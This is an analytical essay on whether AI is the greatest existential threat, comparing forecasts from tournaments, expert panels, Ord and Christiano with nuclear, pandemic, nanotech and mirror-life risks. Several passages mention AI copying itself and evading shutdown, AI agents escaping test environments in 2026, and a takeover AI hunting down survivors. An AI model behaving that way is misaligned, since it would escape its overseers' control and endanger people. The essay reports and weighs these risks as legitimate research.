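Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes the scientists saying they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species. Nordmann complained that almost any imaginary danger meets this standard. But the scientists also explained how the harm would happen, and other researchers can check much of that explanation without making a living mirror cell.

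Nobody has settled the question of mirror life. The Congressional Research Service said in 2025 that it was not yet technically feasible, and that some scientists thought it would take more than ten years and a great deal of money. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) still called it hypothetical. The people who warned about mirror bacteria don't believe anyone is now trying to make them.

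The response to mirror life has been unusually fast for something no one has made. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss it, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop in the United States. ECOticias reports that a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium and that two foundations said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government should start now on laws and treaties, because these take a long time, and should not rely much on countermeasures. In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that there may be a way to detect mirror organisms before the organisms themselves exist.

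### What settled the arguments

How speculative a fear looked at first was a poor guide to whether it came true. In the summer of 1938, no one knew of a material that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and the idea's inventor was discouraged, but seven years later bombs based on it destroyed two cities. The fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere proved groundless, even though it came from some of the world's best physicists, who were designing the bomb themselves.

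Reputation was a poor guide too. Rutherford knew more about the nucleus than almost anyone, and he was still wrong. In his open letter, Drexler teased Smalley with Smalley's own rule that scientists who say something is possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and those who say it is impossible are probably wrong. Drexler and Rutherford both fit the rule, but the physicists who said the air would not burn do not, because they were right.

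These arguments ended when people found something to measure or calculate. Physicists could count the neutrons from a split uranium atom and compare the energy burning air would gain with what it would lose. Biologists could check whether altered bacteria survived. The argument about nanotechnology never reached this stage, because the committee that most wanted to know the error rates had no experiments to examine.

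Here is how AI compares:

| Danger | What people could test early | Serious effort to build it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | Neutrons released per split atom | Yes, from the early 1940s | Built in 12 years |
| Ignition of the air | Energy gained and lost | Yes, the bomb itself | Impossible |
| Recombinant DNA | Survival of altered bacteria | Yes | In everyday use |
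| Nanoweapons | A few single reactions | No | Not built |
| Mirror bacteria | Parts of the immune response | No, researchers stopped | Not built |
| Superintelligence | Behaviour of weaker systems | Yes, on a huge scale | Not built |

AI's funding and recent progress make it look much more like the nuclear chain reaction in the 1940s than like nanotechnology in 2006. Drexler, Marblestone and Jones attributed nanotechnology's stall to a shortage of support and a lack of results. Those explanations don't seem to fit AI, so anyone who expects it to stall too would need a different reason.

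Nobody has found an AI equivalent of the neutron count for chain reactions. The closest is recalcitrance, a term in the formula Benthall discusses. If recalcitrance stayed low, AI progress could run away, much as a chain reaction does when each split atom sets off more than one other, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it. They are even less likely to find a single number that shows whether a superintelligence would turn against people. Tests on today's models help, but a model that behaves well when it is weak might not do so when it is powerful.

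The nanotechnology case counts more heavily against confident claims about harm. Bostrom and many of the people at the Oxford conference considered nanotechnology a leading extinction risk because a design seemed to obey the laws of physics, but they had very little evidence about the steps in between. The takeover argument depends on a similar leap from what a superintelligence could do to what it would do. However, the feared technology was never built, so nobody found out whether the fears about its use were right. The case shows that this group could badly overestimate how soon a technology would arrive, which is a reason to discount their figures for AI. But AI's recent progress is more direct evidence about its arrival than their record is.

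A warning can also stop people from building the technology that would show whether the warning was right. If nobody ever makes mirror bacteria, people in 2060 may remember them as a false alarm or as a disaster that 38 scientists helped to avoid, and it will be hard to tell which is right. The same would be true of superintelligence if governments banned it.

### The trouble with a record of survivors

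The five cases are a small, non-random sample. Two come from the same bomb project, the chain reaction is famous because it worked, and nanotechnology is on the list because it resembles AI. Even if the sample were random and exactly one of the five fears had come true, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of such fears that come true would run from less than 1% to more than 70%.

The list also leaves out dangers that nobody feared. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and it took more than 40 years for anyone to warn that they could destroy the ozone layer.

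The past is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction because only survivors can look back on it. If a thousand planets like Earth each ran an experiment with an even chance of killing everyone, about 500 would survive, and historians on every surviving planet would record that the pessimists were wrong. Bostrom makes the same point about evolution. Even if intelligent life had died out on nearly all other planets, people would still find themselves on one where it had survived, so their luck so far is no reason to expect more.

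This also weakens the mild evidence that civilisation's survival since 2021 provides against Sotos's figures. It is still some evidence, because Sotos counts collapses that would leave people alive to notice. The same problem makes the world's survival in July 1945 a poor reason to think that the test was safe. The energy calculation is a much better reason, because it doesn't depend on anybody having survived the explosion.

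## Estimates that rank AI against other threats

The record of earlier fears can't provide a probability of extinction, so any ranking of AI against other dangers relies on somebody's judgement. At the Oxford conference in 2008, the median participant thought nanoweapons were as likely as superintelligence to end humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put AI clearly first. He estimated the chance that each danger would destroy humanity's long-term potential within about a century, giving AI 10%, engineered pandemics 3.3%, nuclear war 0.1% and natural pandemics 0.01%. His total for all causes was one in six, so AI made up 60% of it.

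### The 2022 tournament

Ord's figures are one philosopher's opinion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people forecast the same dangers and argued about them for four months. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains that the organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who argued again and revised their forecasts.

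A correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, so for questions about distant dates the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

The questions defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table compares the superforecasters' medians for 2100, from a summary by Hadshar and the institute, with Ord's estimates for 2120.

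| Danger | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ord's existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 16.67% |

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing the subject could spread dangerous information.

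### Which danger comes first

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. But they ranked AI first for extinction risk, at about five times the risk from nuclear war.

Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures roughly shows why the order changes. By this estimate, an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would have about an 18% chance of going on to kill nearly everyone, compared with less than 2% for a nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a review of the results by the blogger Scott Alexander, points out that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive at least the blasts of a nuclear war, whereas an AI might deliberately hunt down survivors. Some participants doubted that an AI would do this, since killing millions of people in remote places would take a lot of resources and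 gain it little.

The order also depends on the date. Here are the superforecasters' medians again:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

For the years up to 2030, superforecasters rated nuclear war as more likely than AI to reach both thresholds, and ten times as likely to cause extinction. A government planning for this decade could therefore worry more about nuclear war, while a philosopher thinking about the century could read the same forecasts and worry more about AI.

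Ord and the superforecasters agree that AI is the most likely of these dangers to end humanity, but they rank engineered pandemics and nuclear war in opposite orders. Ord put engineered pandemics at 33 times the risk of nuclear war, while superforecasters put nuclear war at about seven times the risk of engineered pathogens. Ord's definition was broader because it included a collapse that leaves many people alive but with no hope of recovery. That helps explain why his figures are higher, but it doesn't obviously explain why the order is reversed.

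The superforecasters' extinction figures for named dangers add up to less than half of their 1% total, so AI accounts for about four fifths of the named risk but less than two fifths of the total. The gap may exist because medians don't have to add up, or because the forecasters left room for dangers nobody had listed.

The experts were more worried. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader quotes 0.55% as the experts' median for extinction by nuclear war. The median for engineered pathogens was 1%. Experts therefore put AI first too, but each figure comes from specialists in that field, so the ranking compares different groups of people. Specialists may have chosen their field because they thought it was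 dangerous. The samples were also small, and only seven biorisk experts answered the survey held after the tournament.

### Why nobody changed their mind

The organisers had hoped that experts and superforecasters would persuade each other, but hardly anyone did. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

One reason to discount the experts is that they may have been unusually interested in existential risk, which is a major concern of the effective altruism movement. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51% against 19%), and those who stayed may have been the ones with a particular interest in the subject. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He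 also thought the debate was spread too thinly over dozens of questions.

The results of reciprocal scoring point towards lower risks. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts, just five people, put it at 0.24%. However, superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group who have talked to one another a lot, so this could reflect familiarity more than insight.

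Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so because nobody would soon prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

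### What the first results showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the answers to the 38 questions, out of the tournament's 172, that had been resolved by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
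|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so they were not independent. If they had been, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters', which would be nearly decisive in favour of the experts on AI progress. If the results simply rose and fell together, the factor would be only between two and four.

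Participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group was no more accurate than either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

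People who did well on these questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term risk than people who did badly. The institute had hoped the results would show whose extinction forecasts deserved more trust. They do not show that the extinction figures are wrong, since questions about test scores and the price of hydrogen may measure a different skill.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters' median was a sixth of the experts'. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after the technology arrives, so a higher-than-expected score on a mathematics test does little to resolve it.

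The next large batch of forecasting questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Eight weeks of debate

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31.

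The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though three of the six people who lowered their estimates gave a reason outside the debate, that politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

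Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. Even the answer to this question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The escapes of AI agents from test environments in 2026 are roughly the kind of evidence they wanted, although escaping a test shows much less ability than surviving independently would.

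Despite their different headline figures, the groups gave similar answers to some other questions. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. "Very bad" includes the loss of half the population or widespread misery, as well as extinction.

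The two groups disagreed mostly about speed. The median worried expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is a measurement, and it is hard to see what evidence from the next few years would persuade someone to switch.

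Several sceptics also objected to the label. One said that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

These forecasts predate most of the progress described earlier. The institute now runs a monthly survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions.

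The most useful comparison so far comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports answers from May and June. It uses the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, but asks about two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians for an AI catastrophe were:

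| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert. The median share was 67% with rapid progress, more than all other causes combined, and about 30% with slow progress. In the 2022 tournament, which involved a different group of people, the superforecasters' figure for an AI catastrophe was about 24% of their total.

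The survey doesn't compare AI with nuclear war or pandemics individually, so in the slow future, AI could be the largest single danger with 30% of the risk, or nuclear war could be larger. The shares also depend on what people count as an AI catastrophe. Forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every possible disaster that a catastrophe without AI was hard to imagine, whereas others counted the main non-AI dangers separately. The same double counting allows one plague to be blamed on both AI and biotechnology.

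Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel raised its forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as the experts did. Their most common answer in 2025 was that AI would matter about as much as the leading technology of a decade, such as credit cards, but by 2026 it was that AI would matter about as much as the leading technology of a century, such as electricity.

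Many other estimates concern AI alone. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that 272 AI experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next five years at 10% or more. The researchers asked about 24 categories of AI risk but not other dangers, so their result can't show whether AI is the greatest threat.

### Paul Christiano's warning

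The same problem affects the most alarming statement of autumn 2026. Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military.

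Christiano, an OpenAI board member, puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 10% in the coming year (Constantin, 2026) and close to 50% over three years if AI companies fail to act (EconoTimes, 2026). If both estimates rest on the same assumption, he must expect the risk to grow, because a steady 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years. To reach 50%, the risk in each of the last two years would have to be about 25%.

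This is far above the 1% by 2030 that the panel estimated even with rapid progress, but the two figures describe different events. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but that doesn't rule out most people surviving. The panel's threshold would not count a takeover that killed less than a tenth of humanity.

Christiano gave no figures for nuclear war or engineered pandemics alongside these. Someone who accepted his 10% would almost certainly rank AI first, since hardly anyone thinks another danger has a 10% chance of ending human control of the world within a year. But that ranking would depend on one man's estimate for AI and the reader's own estimates for the other threats.

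### Whether the probabilities are fit for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not use any of these estimates. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter only by citing the frequency of similar events, a reliable theory, or a record of good forecasts.

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is much help in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. With asteroids, theory helps fill the gaps in the record. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and they use physics to estimate how often large ones should occur and how much damage they would do. AI risk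 depends on technology and politics, for which nobody has a comparable theory.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence that they can estimate very small probabilities accurately. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%. The second could overestimate extinction risk a thousandfold. They calculate that, with a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell with 95% confidence which one was better.

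That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and about a hundred thousand would be enough. If every question concerned an event with less than a 1% chance, about a thousand would be enough. An institute could ask that many, though it is a lot. It would still have to assume that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to forecasting the end of the world.

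The forecasts vary widely. A quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The wording of a question can change the answers even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave answers about a million times lower when they had to express the risk of extinction as odds, such as "one in a million", instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought this probably affected the tournament's participants less, because they had more experience with probabilities or had already formed a view. That may be right, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would lower a forecast about a thousandfold.

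Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. They do support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and Narayanan co-authored the report on the monthly panel.

### The reply that every policy implies a probability

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, disagrees in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that putting probabilities on unique or rare events is useful for policy. The main reason to agree with her is that a government can't avoid the issue by refusing to give a probability.

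Suppose a safety law would cost $100 billion and reduce the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. If a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, the law is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.0125%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI experts' estimate of 3% are both far above that threshold, so it hardly matters which is right. If the law cost $10 trillion, the threshold would be 1.25%, and the choice would depend on which group the government believed.

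Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objects that it is hard to see how they can know whether a policy would raise or lower that risk if nobody can estimate it.

Their partial answer is that governments should prefer policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be, since such policies need no estimate. They also think that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and forecasters' feeling that the risk is about 3% isn't much of a reason. I find this a convincing objection to presenting a guess as a precise number, but a weaker objection to using guesses at all, because doing nothing also exposes people to a risk they might reasonably reject.

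### Ranking with unreliable figures

A ranking can be right even if every figure in it is wrong. If forecasters exaggerate all dangers tenfold, for example, the order doesn't change. There is some evidence for this kind of shared error, since participants in the 2022 tournament who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and pathogens, apparently because some people are more pessimistic in general.

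Errors that affect one danger more than another are a bigger problem for a ranking. The estimates for AI depend much more on untested reasoning than those for nuclear war, so they could easily be further from the truth.

As a made-up example, suppose there is about a two in three chance that the superforecasters' AI estimates are within a factor of ten of what perfect reasoning from the evidence would give, and the same chance that their nuclear estimates are within a factor of three. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. There would then be about a 74% chance that AI is the greater extinction risk, and about a 60% chance that nuclear war is more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

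Ord, the superforecasters and the 2022 experts all put AI first among extinction threats over the century, though their totals for all threats range from 1% to almost 17%. Such agreement would normally strengthen the case for ranking AI first, but the groups had read many of the same arguments and could have made the same mistake. In 2008, people who had thought hard about extinction agreed that nanoweapons belonged at the top of the list.

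## Setting priorities among uncertain dangers

Donors and governments have to decide which dangers to work on before anyone settles whether AI is the greatest. Their decision depends less on that ranking than it might seem.

### What the next billion dollars would do

The risk that a sum of money removes is the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it that the money eliminates. Here is a made-up comparison of a large danger that is hard to reduce and a smaller one that is easier:

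| Danger | Risk this century | Share removed by $1 billion | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 5% | 0.1% | 0.005 percentage points |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.5% | 5% | 0.025 percentage points |

If AI poses a 5% risk and pandemics a 0.5% risk, AI is ten times as dangerous. But if a billion dollars could remove either 0.1% of the AI risk or 5% of the pandemic risk, spending it on pandemics would remove five times as much risk overall. With the other figures unchanged, AI would be the better use of the money only if its risk were above 25%, or if the money could remove more than 0.5% of it. Someone who put the AI risk at 1% and someone who put it at 20% would therefore both choose pandemics.

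The best use of money changes as the easiest work gets done. If each further billion spent on pandemics removes half as much risk as the one before, the fourth removes only about 0.003 points. A donor with $4 billion should then give $3 billion to pandemics and $1 billion to AI.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make rough estimates for real projects. Converted to a common scale, they come to:

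| Work | Risk removed per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey up to 2012 | 1 in 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 1 in 360 billion |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 1 in 550 million |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 in 100,000 |

The asteroid survey removed more than twice as much risk per dollar as the pandemic spending would, although pandemics are a much larger danger. But astronomers have now found nearly all the biggest asteroids, so searching for the rest is poor value for money.

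AI ranks far ahead, but its estimate has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe this century, which is lower than most published estimates, and guess that spending $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Even if their result were a thousand times too high, AI would still rank first. However, if Nielsen is right that safety research mainly makes powerful AI easier to sell, the true figure could be zero or negative. The estimate also dates from a time when only one major foundation focused on AI safety, spending under $30 million a year, and Greaves and MacAskill say this neglect is crucial to their argument.

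Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates a much larger budget in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He first assumes a 1% risk of extinction that spending could halve, and values an American life at about $10 million. He concludes that it would be worth spending 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, even if future generations are given no weight. He also runs 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. Spending at least 1% of GDP was worthwhile in 65% of them, but spending nothing was best in a third, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

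At that scale, governments could no longer judge each danger separately. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine two disasters that would each halve future consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, and society would pay up to 40%. But once it has paid to prevent one, it would give up only 33% of what remains to prevent the other, so it should prevent only one. In another example, with three disasters, the best plan is to prevent the two lesser ones and leave the worst.

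### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule doesn't automatically favour AI. In the made-up comparison above, the first billion would still go to pandemics, because that raises the chance of an OK outcome by more. But the rule puts existential risk ahead of everything else, so a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would take priority over preventing a war that killed a hundred million people without threatening humanity's survival.

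MacAskill and Assadi's *Against Maxipok* describes a case where following the maxipok rule would do harm. Terrorists with biological weapons pose a 1% risk of extinction, and a strong world government could remove it. But the government would also make authoritarianism permanent, which would lower the value of the whole future by 5%. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Maxipok still recommends the government because it removes the risk of extinction.

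The rule works well if nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, since different groups might control different shares of the future, and some might use theirs better than others. If they are right, an AI that protected people through permanent surveillance could do more harm than good even if it reduced existential risk.

### When tiny probabilities take over

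Maxipok also seems to let a minute chance of saving humanity outweigh almost anything. Bostrom himself illustrated a general form of this problem in *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009). An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. He values his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. On average, Pascal would gain 100 happy days and lose one, so he hands over the wallet.

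Whatever probability Pascal assigns, the mugger can promise a larger reward. Pascal could escape by lowering the probability as the promise grows. He does this earlier in the story, when he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres, but he then assigns the same probability to any promise. In a later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint without claiming magic powers. The stranger's argument relies on the minute chance that an everyday act could affect humanity's long-term future.

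Ignoring small probabilities also leads to problems. Suppose someone offers you a series of gambles, each with 99% of the previous chance of winning but a prize ten times as good. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,300 steps the chance of winning is one in ten billion. To avoid ending up there, you have to refuse a prize ten times as good at some step because of a 1% relative drop in your chances.

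There is no agreed probability at which the worry begins. Greaves and MacAskill point out that wearing a helmet to cycle 35 miles is a sensible response to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Some comparisons:

| Decision | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|
| Removing a tenth of a 0.38% extinction risk | 1 in 2,600 |
| Spending $1 billion on AI safety, on Greaves and MacAskill's figures | 1 in 100,000 |
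| Giving $10,000 to AI safety, on the same figures | 1 in 10 billion |
| Paying Pascal's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

The 0.38% is the superforecasters' median estimate for AI, and the experts' median was higher. For a whole society, published AI estimates are therefore far above the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. A single donor's chance of making a difference is much closer to those probabilities, though 100,000 such donors would together have the same effect as the billion dollars. If it is reasonable for them to act as a group, it would be odd to call each of them a victim of Pascal's mugging.

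The worry is more serious when the case for a project depends on an enormous future population. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $100 gift to find the remaining asteroids has less than one chance in three quintillion of preventing extinction. But they estimate that there could be 10²⁴ future people, so the gift would save about 300,000 lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 for $100 of malaria nets.

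Spending on AI safety can save more lives than spending on the nets even without counting such a large population. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, $100 for AI safety saves about 0.008 lives if the risk is 0.1%, which is fewer than the nets save, and 0.08 if the risk is 1%, which is more. Both figures still depend on the guess about what $1 billion can achieve.

### Precaution on every side

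Another approach is to take precautions without waiting for probabilities. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) quotes a classic version of the precautionary principle, from a 1998 conference in Wisconsin. This version calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". On a modest reading, the principle means that a lack of proof doesn't justify ignoring a danger. That is a fair answer to people who dismiss AI risk as speculative, but it applies equally to nanoweapons and mirror bacteria, so it doesn't give AI priority over them.

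A stronger version of the precautionary principle would restrict a technology until its makers could prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "literally paralyzing" in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. The risk of a takeover is a reason to stop developing AI, but stopping may make it harder to guard against the next pandemic. *AI Ethics Is the Precautionary Principle Helpful*, from Ethics Unwrapped, gives faster vaccine development as an example of what people could lose by holding AI back.

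Sunstein still thinks it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, as he says in *Paralyzing Principle*. In *Laws of Fear*, he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for only the most serious risks, along with close attention to costs and benefits.

Precaution works best when only one of the options could end in catastrophe. Scientists who give up on mirror bacteria lose some interesting research, but hardly anyone thinks this would lead to human extinction. With AI, if Bostrom is right that a superintelligence could remove other existential risks, both building it and not building it could end in catastrophe. Someone then has to judge which choice is more likely to do so, using unreliable probabilities.

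### Whether AI risk is a distraction

Many critics think that talk of extinction takes attention away from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation, invading privacy and treating people unfairly. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument like this:

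1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for regulating themselves.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Politicians concentrate their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harm AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts people from that harm.

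They find little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives have also long dominated policy discussions in other industries, and tobacco companies did so by playing down risks. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

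They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one problem doesn't always reduce attention to another. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data might reduce unfair treatment now but do nothing to prevent a takeover. Overall, they consider the argument largely unsupported.

The critics could still be right, even though this evaluation shows that they haven't proved their case. Attention to present harms may have grown, as Swoboda and colleagues say, but less than it would have without the talk of extinction. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in AI development.

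Experiments provide better evidence. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to some of their 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In one of the three experiments, people rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A larger experiment found no such effect. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

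Participants read only five headlines, far less than years of news coverage, and they weren't awarding grants or writing laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction haven't mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

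### What both sides have reason to do

Some measures are worth taking whether or not AI is the greatest threat. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney list pandemic preparedness and efforts to avoid war between great powers among the ways to reduce existential risk. Covid-19 killed more than seven million people, so even someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has good reason to want better vaccines and faster detection of outbreaks. Secure hospitals and power grids would help against criminals now and AI agents in the future, as would better guarded laboratories and weapons, which Sotos recommends.

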